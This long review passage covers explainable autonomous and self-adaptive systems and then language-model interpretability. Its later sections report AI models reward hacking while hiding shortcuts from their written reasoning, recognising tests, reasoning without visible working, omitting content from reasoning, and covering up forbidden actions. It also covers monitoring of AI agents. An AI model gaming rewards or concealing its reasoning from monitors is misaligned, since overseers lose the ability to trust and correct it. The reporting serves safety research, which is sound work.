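Researchers have proposed far more self-explaining machines than they have tested with people. Most of the experiments used videos or simulators, and in several, a person wrote the explanations in advance. The experiments still show how the content and timing of an explanation affect people, and how an explanation can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

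### Operators of underwater vehicles

The operator of an autonomous underwater vehicle usually cannot see it, and communication under water is slow and unreliable. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, a 2022 paper on such vehicles, warns that operators who lose trust in a vehicle may interrupt its mission unnecessarily.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) studied MIRIAM, a chat assistant that runs beside a map of the mission. They asked an expert to watch videos of missions and explain aloud why the vehicle did each thing, then turned this account into a tree of possible reasons. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, MIRIAM checks which reasons fit the mission so far and rates its confidence in each as high (above 80%), medium or low (below 40%). It then fills in fixed sentence templates, because customers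 such as the military preferred consistent wording. Blumreiter and colleagues later used the same kind of tree of reasons for their roadworks example.

At one point in a mission, MIRIAM had two possible answers to this question, both with medium confidence. The vehicle might be surfacing to fix its position by GPS or moving to a safe depth. The researchers compared giving all the possible reasons in detail, only the most likely one in detail, and all of them in brief. The detailed version added, for example, that a GPS fix improves the quality of the survey data.

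All 21 participants worked with software for underwater vehicles, and seven saw each version. They watched three mission videos, shown alongside an operator's questions and MIRIAM's answers, and rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

| Average score | All reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | All reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
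| Helped me understand what the vehicles were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Trust in the system (out of 100) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

The brief list of all reasons scored significantly higher than the other two on both questions about understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. Specialists probably gained little from the extra detail because they already knew why a vehicle needs GPS. In the second video, the most likely reason changed between questions, so MIRIAM's answers seemed inconsistent when it gave only one reason. But by the third video, the group that saw one reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so the ranking might not hold over longer missions.

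These ratings show only whether people felt they understood, because the experiment didn't require anyone to predict or diagnose anything. It also had no group without explanations. The analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than seven people per group can justify. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), a later paper on MIRIAM, describes the improvement in operators' mental models as marginal.

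*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* describes a way to reduce the expert's work by training a decision tree to imitate the vehicle's decision-making software and turning the tree's output into sentences. The tree is a surrogate model, so its explanations are faithful only where it matches the software.

### When a robot fails

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, tested whether people understood a robot correctly. They analysed responses from 238 online participants, who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its mission in five different ways. After each video, participants chose the fault from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did both again after reading the robot's explanation.

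The researchers wrote explanations that covered up to three things: the robot's current action, its earlier actions and the circumstances. When the battery was low, for example, the description of the current action was only that the robot could not follow its planned path. The earlier actions were setting out and then slowing to a stop, and the circumstances were that the robot had been working hard and was low on power. A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal.

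| Explanation | Correct identification of the fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only (control) | Little change | Little change |
| Current action | No improvement | Little change |
| Current and earlier actions | No improvement | Higher |
| Current action and circumstances | Better | Higher |
| All three | Better | Higher |

The third row is worrying because participants who read the robot's history without the circumstances became more confident, although their accuracy fell slightly (not significantly). They had just watched the robot slow down and stop, so the message mostly repeated what they had seen. Tools that answer questions by retrieving events from a system's history could have the same effect if they leave out the cause.

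The benefit of including the circumstances is less surprising, since someone choosing a fault from a list should find the battery problem easily after reading that the robot was low on power. In a real robot, the hard part is finding the cause, which the researchers had done in advance. The full explanation also produced the most trust, significantly more than the control message or the current action alone. But the robot had failed all five test missions, so it isn't obvious that more trust was appropriate.

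The results of the two experiments support different conclusions about how much an explanation should include. Robb and colleagues tested lay people, and they suggest that expert operators might find the full explanations too long.

### What a car tells its driver, and when

A driver has less time to read or ask questions than the operator of an underwater vehicle. For *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested short spoken messages on 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, some drivers heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither.

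Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the car's action, but hearing both the action and the reason led to the safest driving, though also to more negative feelings. Hearing only the action led to poor driving, perhaps because drivers still had to work out what the car was reacting to.

All these messages came before the car acted. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Na Du and colleagues, 2019) compared different timings with 32 people in a simulator. Each person tried four versions of an automated car: one gave no explanations, one explained its actions beforehand, one explained them afterwards, and one explained an action and then asked the driver to approve or reject it. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained its actions beforehand, but the timing made no difference to their anxiety or mental workload. This is some support for explaining actions in advance, at least when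 the car's next action is already determined.

The messages in both experiments were scripted, but a working system has to find the reason for an explanation itself and determine when to give it. Beyer and colleagues describe a system by Kridalukmana and colleagues that does both in a driving simulator. It represents the situation as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. One component monitors this network, and another generates an explanation when an event calls for one. The explanations then appear in videos of the simulated drive. Ziesche and colleagues trained a neural network to detect unusual behaviour in a model car and assign it to one of a list of known causes, so it cannot identify a cause that is missing from the list.

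Work on ferries is at an earlier stage. Al-Falouji and colleagues proposed a passenger ferry that would detect anomalies in its own behaviour, use causal learning to find their causes, and explain the anomalies to passengers and crew. Beyer and colleagues, who wrote their review as part of a German project on a self-explaining ferry, classify the proposal as theoretical.

### Splitting a decision into its goals

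Software that adapts by reinforcement learning needs a different kind of explanation, because one decision can serve several goals and a neural network may hold everything the software has learned about them. Feit and colleagues introduced XRL-DINE to provide such explanations. It is mainly for developers, who have to write the reward function that scores the system's results. A mistake in that function can teach the system the wrong behaviour.

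Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, applied XRL-DINE to SWIM, a simulated web service much like the news site in the earlier example. SWIM can add or remove servers, and it can change how many of its pages include optional content such as recommendations. Its reward function is

$$R = 4R_{\text{satisfaction}} + 2R_{\text{revenue}} + R_{\text{costs}}$$

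XRL-DINE trains a separate sub-agent for each goal. Sub-agent $k$ estimates $Q_k(s,a)$, the reward that its goal will collect in the long run if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The system adds up the three estimates for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. To make the goals easier to compare, XRL-DINE also subtracts each sub-agent's estimate for its worst action:

$$D_k(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q_k(s,a')$$

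The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern of a decision that Metzger and colleagues analyse.

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Add a server | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Remove a server | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The system changes nothing. This beats adding a server because it scores 2 points better on costs and only 1 point worse on revenue. Satisfaction contributes most to the winning total, but it would contribute just as much if the system added a server, so a developer who looked only at the largest number would misunderstand why the system didn't add one.

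XRL-DINE also flags decisions as "uncertain" when a sub-agent would have clearly preferred a different action, although "contested" might be a better word. It then fills in a template sentence. Here the result would be that adding a server would be better for revenue, but changing nothing is currently more important for user satisfaction. The template names the goal that contributed most to the chosen action, so it gives the wrong reason here even though the numbers behind it are right.

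A third display marks states from which every available action seems to lead to a worse state, or every one to a better state. To find them, XRL-DINE needs another neural network that predicts the next state, and errors in those predictions can produce misleading marks. Developers can adjust how large a difference must be before the tool highlights it. On 62,000 time steps of SWIM data, changing the threshold for contested decisions varied the share of highlighted steps from almost none to all.

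In one example, traffic to the service increased while the system reduced its servers from ten to eight and stopped showing optional content. The displays showed that the system was giving up revenue to keep users satisfied and costs low. A developer who would rather pay for more servers could change the weights in the reward function. However, the technique is meant for a system that has finished its initial learning. It would help less just after such a change, while the system was still acting on what it had learned under the old weights.

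### Testing the dashboard with software engineers

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE with 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. Participants used an interactive dashboard covering 21 time steps of SWIM to answer eight single-choice questions, such as why the system had made a decision or which goal an alternative would have served. They answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with an expected 21% from random guessing. The share of correct answers ranged from 61% to 94% across the eight questions.

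The study had no control group because the researchers thought that people without the dashboard could only guess, which would make the comparison unfair. But the participants had also read about the system's goals and the typical effects of its actions, so informed guesses might be much more accurate than random ones. The questions were about information on the dashboard, so a correct answer mainly shows that a person could read the dashboard. A harder and more relevant test would be to put a mistake in the reward function and see whether developers find it.

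The dashboard was difficult to read. Only 22 of the 54 participants correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory material, and those 22 scored 82% on the main questions. Of all the ease-of-use ratings, 53% were positive and 28% negative.

For the journal version of the study, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison of 73 software engineers, divided into a group with the dashboard and a group without it. They also asked participants how confident they were in their answers, which matters because Robb and colleagues had found that an explanation can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

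The 2023 paper suggested turning the displays into a conversation. Metzger and two colleagues have since developed Chat4XAI, a chatbot that uses a large language model to explain such decisions in ordinary language, according to paluno, their institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen.

### Counterfactuals for a bike-sharing network

Developers may also want to know what would have led a learning system to act differently. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present EARL, a software library that answers such questions, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. They tested it on a five-station simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step, the system can move up to ten bikes from one station to another. It loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves, so moving thousands of bikes to prevent one shortage should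 improve its score.

EARL includes four methods for finding a counterfactual, here a situation in which the system would have made a different choice. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on past data to turn the current situation into a similar one that leads to another action. The other three, all versions of RACCER, search through sequences of actions in the simulation. RACCER-HTS and RACCER-Advance look for future events that would change the decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for changes in past events that would have led to a different decision. Only the RACCER methods take into account whether the system could reach the new situation and how many actions that would take.

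| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER-HTS | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 14 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 0.001 seconds | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Explanations that passed a plausibility check | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plausibility check applied basic rules, such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has spaces. The RACCER methods should pass automatically because they only find situations that the simulation can produce. The fastest method broke at least one rule in 18% of its explanations, and a dispatcher would have good reason to ignore an explanation that put 40 bikes in 30 spaces. But 35 seconds is a long time to wait for an answer about a car, though probably acceptable for a developer.

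All four methods found an explanation for 99 of the 100 situations tested. Gajcin and colleagues chose these from 306 situations because the choice of action mattered most in them, so the result may not hold for routine decisions. The experiment shows that the software can produce counterfactuals for a fairly realistic system, but they did not ask people to use the explanations, so it does not show that a dispatcher would understand the system better with them.

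### Six levels of self-explanation

In their 2026 review, Beyer and colleagues tried to establish how far the whole field has got. They searched four databases in April 2025 and found 507 papers, of which they kept 105. They then took the 24 that met their definition (features, a reason and steps) and rated them on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the system can do |
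|---|---|
| 0 | It offers no explanation that meets the definition |
| 1 | It has an explanation that somebody can retrieve while it runs |
| 2 | It recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted |
| 3 | It tailors explanations to different audiences, such as users and developers |
| 4 | It adapts explanations to individual needs or elaborates when asked |
| 5 | It can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience |

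Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. Eleven of the 24 approaches are conceptual, so their ratings describe what their designers hope to achieve. Of the 13 realised approaches, eight are at Level 1 and five are at Level 2. The Level 2 systems include Kridalukmana and colleagues' driving system, Ziesche and colleagues' model car and Houzé and colleagues' smart home.

The review is inconsistent about the most ambitious design. In the text, MAB-EX, Blumreiter and colleagues' framework for adding explanations to a running system, is described as the only approach that conceptually reaches Level 4. But the table rates MAB-EX at Level 3 and Drechsler and colleagues' design at Level 4. The two are in adjacent rows, so somebody may have swapped the ratings. The Level 4 rating is for a plan in either case, but it fits MAB-EX better because that framework is supposed to learn an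 individual's preferences from follow-up questions.

The scale measures what a system can do, but it is a poor measure of whether the system's explanations are good. A system that volunteers false explanations could reach Level 2, above one that gives accurate answers only on request, which stays at Level 1. EARL can explore hypothetical situations, which is part of Level 5, but it would also be at Level 1 at best because it does so only when asked. Explanations on request might be enough for an expert who knows what to ask.

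The review also leaves out some of the better-tested work, including MIRIAM and XRL-DINE. Its search required a term such as "self-explaining" or "self-diagnosis", so it could easily miss research that uses other words. The finding about Level 2 therefore applies only to the systems in the review, although none of the experiments described here suggests that a much more capable system exists.

### Should a ranking of features count?

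Beyer and colleagues' decision to exclude LIME and SHAP is debatable. They argue that a doctor shown a medical scan with highlighted pixels still has to work out how those pixels relate to the diagnosis. The news site's traffic forecast gives this argument some support, as does Robb and colleagues' study, in which participants did not identify faults better until the explanation included the circumstances.

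But the review does not apply this standard consistently. One Level 2 system for an aircraft assembly line finds the most important inputs to a neural network and presents them with an analysis of bottlenecks and a written report. Another detects camouflaged objects and produces a heat map and a percentage for how much each part reveals the object. Both seem to qualify because they add text or further analysis to what is basically a ranking.

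A Level 1 system is harder to justify. It asks a large language model whether a web address is a phishing attempt and why, with the reasons limited to forty words. The output reads like an explanation and can contain features, a reason and steps, but nothing ensures that the stated reasons produced the answer. A SHAP ranking is harder to read, but it is calculated from the model by a defined method.

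The definition would be better if it counted a ranking as a partial explanation and required faithfulness, which would exclude some fluent text that now meets it. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their criteria with some flexibility because so few approaches clearly qualified.

### The gap between aims and tests

The second review, *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* by Straub, Sihler and colleagues (2026), is narrower and covers only empirically evaluated approaches to explaining self-adaptive systems. Straub and colleagues found few publications. The approaches differed greatly, and many dealt with only part of the process of explaining.

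Both reviews found little tested work and weak testing. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanation. They report that many researchers prefer measures a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Straub and colleagues found a mismatch between the stated purpose of explanations and how researchers evaluate them, especially when the purpose is trust or understanding. This criticism comes from within the field, as Straub's co-author Verena Klös helped design MAB-EX.

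Several of the experiments above did not directly test what they set out to improve. Gajcin and colleagues begin with users' trust but measure computing time and plausibility. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues wanted operators to have better mental models, and asked the operators whether they thought their models were better. The 2023 study of XRL-DINE was about debugging, but participants did not have to find a bug. Robb and colleagues came closer, because they asked people what was wrong with the robot and checked the answers.

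## Language models and research on network internals, 2020 to 2026

A large language model is a neural network that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adding it. If a user asks why it advised against a loan, it will reply with a fluent paragraph containing features, a reason and steps, which is all that Beyer and colleagues' definition of an explanation requires. But the paragraph may have little to do with how the model arrived at its advice.

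Older explanation methods do not suit language models well. SHAP can divide a credit score among twenty columns of an application form, but a language model may take in thousands of words and produce a page of text, and it uses the same weights for loans, poems and computer code. Researchers therefore looked for explanations in the calculations inside the network and in the reasons the model writes down. Meanwhile, engineers of self-adaptive systems began using language models both to write explanations and to make decisions.

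### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's calculations. The 2020 essay *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah and colleagues, was an early statement of its programme and examined a network that classifies photographs. In this work, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a wheel. A *circuit* is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a neuron that responded to cars took input from neurons for windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. Those weights show how the network detects a car, whereas a heat map shows only where the car is.

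Other neurons made less sense. The most famous, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

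$$\text{cat} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{car} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \text{rain} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. But a concept is easy to recover if it is the only one present. Taking the dot product of the two neurons' values with each concept's direction gives 1 for the right concept and −½ for the other two. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the errors. If a cat and a car appear together, each gives only ½. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

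A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to find these directions without knowing them in advance. It takes the list $x$ of activations, the intermediate numbers at some point in the model, and rebuilds it from a long dictionary of candidate features:

$$a_f = \max(0,\; e_f \cdot x + c_f), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Here $a_f$ is how active feature $f$ is, $e_f$ is the direction that detects the feature, $d_f$ is the direction that writes it back, and $b$ and $c_f$ are constants. Training typically minimises

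$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f a_f$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second discourages using many features at once. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) applied the transcoder, a closely related method, to the small language model GPT-2. In the model's attention components, which control where it draws information from, about 10 to 20 features were active for each piece of text.

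This training does not specify what a feature means, so a person or another language model names each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published an influential paper that applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model. Later work scaled the method up, but even a good dictionary of features does not let researchers read a model like a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features interact through a channel too narrow to keep them all separate. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them that appears to serve a function but doesn't.

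### Why a model gives wrong answers to people with bad intentions

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model got only 62 right (48.1%).

That figure has more than one possible explanation. A model that deliberately withheld every answer would score close to zero, because with two options it could always pick the wrong one. A score near 50% looks more like guessing, but the model could also have withheld the answer to about half the questions. The researchers already knew that the harmful sentence was the cause and wanted to know how it had its effect. A feature attribution would probably just highlight that sentence.

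Language models move information between words by *attention*. At each position, an attention head computes a query $q$, roughly a description of what it is looking for, and compares it with a key $k$ at each earlier position. The higher the score $q \cdot k$, the more information the head copies from that position. If the query is a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and the key is a sum of features with strengths $b_j$ and directions $v_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

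$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i \cdot v_j)$$

In an invented example, a head normally scores the correct option 6 and the wrong one 1, so it copies from the correct option. After the harmful sentence, a "refusal" feature becomes active in the query with strength 2, and a "harm detection" feature becomes active in the correct option's key with strength 1. If $u \cdot v = -2.5$ for this pair, the pair adds 2 × 1 × −2.5 = −5 to the correct option's score, which falls to 1. Both options now have the same score, so the head no longer favors the correct one.

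Goel and colleagues found this mechanism and tested it with *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, or about 120 correct answers, recovering roughly 58 of the 67 that had been lost.

The result is stronger evidence than a heat map because the experiment changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. However, steering can push a feature below its normal level, so the recovery shows that this feature can control the behaviour but not that it was the only cause. Goel and colleagues also ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. They tested only one older model on one unusually simple kind of question.

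### A separate community

Mechanistic interpretability fits the usual definition of explainable AI, and some accounts class it as a branch of the field, but its researchers mostly formed their own community. Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from the saliency maps then popular.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says conventional wisdom held for decades that nobody could understand the insides of neural networks, and that Olah was one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to do so. Amodei admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view. His qualifier "systematic" is necessary because Zeiler and Fergus had already examined a network's inner layers in 2013 and used what they found to improve it.

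Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's 2024 paper *Mechanistic?* described the split from the perspective of language-processing researchers, who already had an interpretability community when the new one formed in parallel. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a claim about causes inside the model, while another mainly identifies a cultural movement. By their account, a paper can count as mechanistic as much for who wrote it as for its method.

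The movement's institutions differ from those of explainable AI. Most of the researchers behind *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) work at AI companies or AI safety organisations, and fewer work at universities. Explainable AI set out to help loan applicants, doctors and intelligence analysts, whereas circuit diagrams and lists of attention heads are for specialists who want to predict or correct a model's behaviour, and would not explain a decision to the phone customer in the Austrian credit case.

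The two fields are closer in their methods than as communities. Concept activation vectors, introduced in 2017, are directions in a network's activations, much like a sparse autoencoder's features, and one of their inventors, Martin Wattenberg, also worked on *Open Problems*. New research also still uses the older field's tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the "J++ lens", a technique for reading which concepts a language model represents partway through its calculations, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015, to get cleaner results.

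### From full understanding to usefulness

By 2025, leading groups were giving up the idea that they had to understand a whole network before their work could be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda mentions the influence of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

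Jack Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The company's interpretability team had concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Another is the need to explain why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

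These statements describe what two teams have chosen to work on and don't prove that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has become much more optimistic. He argues that researchers misread their best-known evidence for superposition. He blames the photograph classifier's muddled later layers on faults in the network's design, which poor tools made look worse. He reports that with ordinary design improvements and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

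Other evidence partly supports this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. This suggests that many neurons are usable as they are, but it does not settle whether a whole network is "clean". Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and Turner and colleagues still treated superposition as a serious obstacle in August 2026. The dispute also has commercial stakes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly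 interested in Cammarata's work.

The new priorities bring the research closer to DARPA's 2017 question of whether explanations help someone do a job. The user is now often an auditor looking for hidden faults in a model.

### Translating activations into sentences

One of the newer tools produces explanations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, $V$, turns a list of activations $x$ into a written description. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. The researchers train both to make

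$$\|x - R(V(x))\|^2$$

as small as possible. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a piece of text in place of the list of features, so nobody has to name the features afterwards.

They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested but had not written this, and other methods corroborated these findings. On a benchmark where automated auditors had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those using the method did better than those without it.

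But the training rewards only good reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, a description could help $R$ through wording that means nothing to a human reader, or contain a false detail that does not harm the reconstruction. The team found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three models it tested. This is reassuring about the average description, but an auditor who relies on a particular sentence still needs a second method to check it.

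### Models that write down their reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to read what it writes. Many models now write out their working in ordinary language before answering, which is called a *chain of thought*. Each new word of the answer depends on this working, whereas reasons the model gives after answering cannot have affected the answer. When a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its working, some of its real reasoning has to appear in the text.

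The reasoning a language model writes out can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. MYCIN displayed the rules it had just applied, but a language model's written reasoning is more output from the same opaque network. It may leave out something that influenced the answer or include steps that made no difference.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced that answer. They gave models a few sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A, followed by a new question. The models tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Each explanation might convince a reader who had not seen the samples. Because the researchers had planted the pattern, they knew what a faithful explanation would have to include.

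Despite such results, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that this would miss some cases. They warned that the opportunity was fragile and asked developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it.

An accident at Google shows one way it can break. The company's models sometimes take shortcuts in training, known as reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. A coding model might, for instance, write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was also acting on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes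 the results:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty changed the model's wording far more than its behavior, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the signs of shortcuts track their actual number, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. By this rough calculation, shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80.

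In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although two small runs cannot establish how large the effect would be in a bigger model. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Hard problems with no visible working

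The other threat to written reasoning is that models need it less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

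One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working, with difficulty estimated by how long a strong competition student would take. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

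So earlier models had to write out some of their reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person twenty minutes, but the newest model does not. Its written reasoning on such a problem may still be accurate, but readers have less reason to assume so, because the model could have reached the same answer without it. The trend is not limited to one company, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

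The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measures whether models can omit content when explicitly told to, not how often they do so in normal use. Developers may not notice this ability unless they look for it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its written reasoning, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

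Written reasoning is still useful. In the Google run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training, and such mentions give a developer something to investigate. A developer learns much less when the reasoning mentions no shortcut, so written reasoning is better for catching some faults than for certifying that a decision was sound. If a bank wanted to show that its model had ignored an applicant's race, the model's own account would be weak evidence.

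### Language models in the adaptation loop

Self-adaptive systems already had a standard structure before language models arrived, the MAPE-K loop. Li and colleagues went through it function by function to see where generative AI could help. They had to draw on four research fields, because the main conferences and journals on self-adaptive systems had published little on the subject. Their roadmap is therefore largely a list of possible uses, including these:

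| Part of the system | What a language model could do |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Turn messy logs into structured data and spot anomalies |
| Analyse and plan | Supply background knowledge to an existing planner, or do the planning itself, perhaps as several agents with different roles |
| Execute | Control a robot directly from images and instructions |
| Knowledge | Build or update models of the system from written descriptions |
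| Contact with people | Infer users' preferences, and explain code, logs or the models behind decisions |

The approach in the last row is a possible solution to an old problem with self-explaining systems. Their designers had relied on sentence templates, which can give the wrong reason, as XRL-DINE's did in the web service example. A language model given the same numbers could produce the right reason and reword the explanation for a manager or an engineer, but it could also repeat the template's mistake in more persuasive language.

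Engineers can reduce this risk by using a formula to make the decision and a language model only to word the explanation. The model's opaque workings then matter less. For the server that the news site rented on Monday, the model could describe the recorded delays and costs, and a simple program could check each figure against the record. If the text also mentioned a crash at a rival site, the program would find no such entry and could delete the claim.

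Suppose instead that the language model does the planning, and it adds a server after the operator instructs it to keep pages fast without overspending. The system no longer has a weight $w$, so nobody can calculate the setting at which the choice would have changed. The model can generate a reason, but that text has the weaknesses already described. Li and colleagues caution that a language model's output simulates human reasoning, but this does not imply that the model reasons as symbolic AI does.

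An engineer could test a planner's stated reason by experiment. If the planner wrote that the server was cheap enough, the engineer can double the price in the saved input and run the planner again, preferably many times because its answers may vary. If it still adds the server at any price, cost was probably not the reason. The formula needed a record of only six numbers, but this test needs the exact instructions, the model version and all its other input. Some planners in the roadmap also summarise their failures and successes for later use, so a note the system wrote in June might explain its choice in December.

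These roles can also be combined in a way that keeps decisions easy to explain. A language model could suggest options the engineers had not considered, such as serving smaller pictures, and the formula could make the choice. The operator would get an exact account of why the formula chose an option, though not of why the model suggested it.

### Explaining software agents

A software agent built on a language model works in a similar loop. It reads the state of a task, writes a command, runs it with a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and continues. Unlike the developers of the GridStix flood sensors, the agent's developers don't specify its possible actions in advance, so there is no goal model to consult when it behaves strangely.

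The first recipient of an agent's explanation is often another machine. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another, reviewing both its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The purpose is to stop harmful actions before they happen. This resembles what Blumreiter and colleagues foresaw, software explaining itself to other software, except that here there is reason to distrust the explanation.

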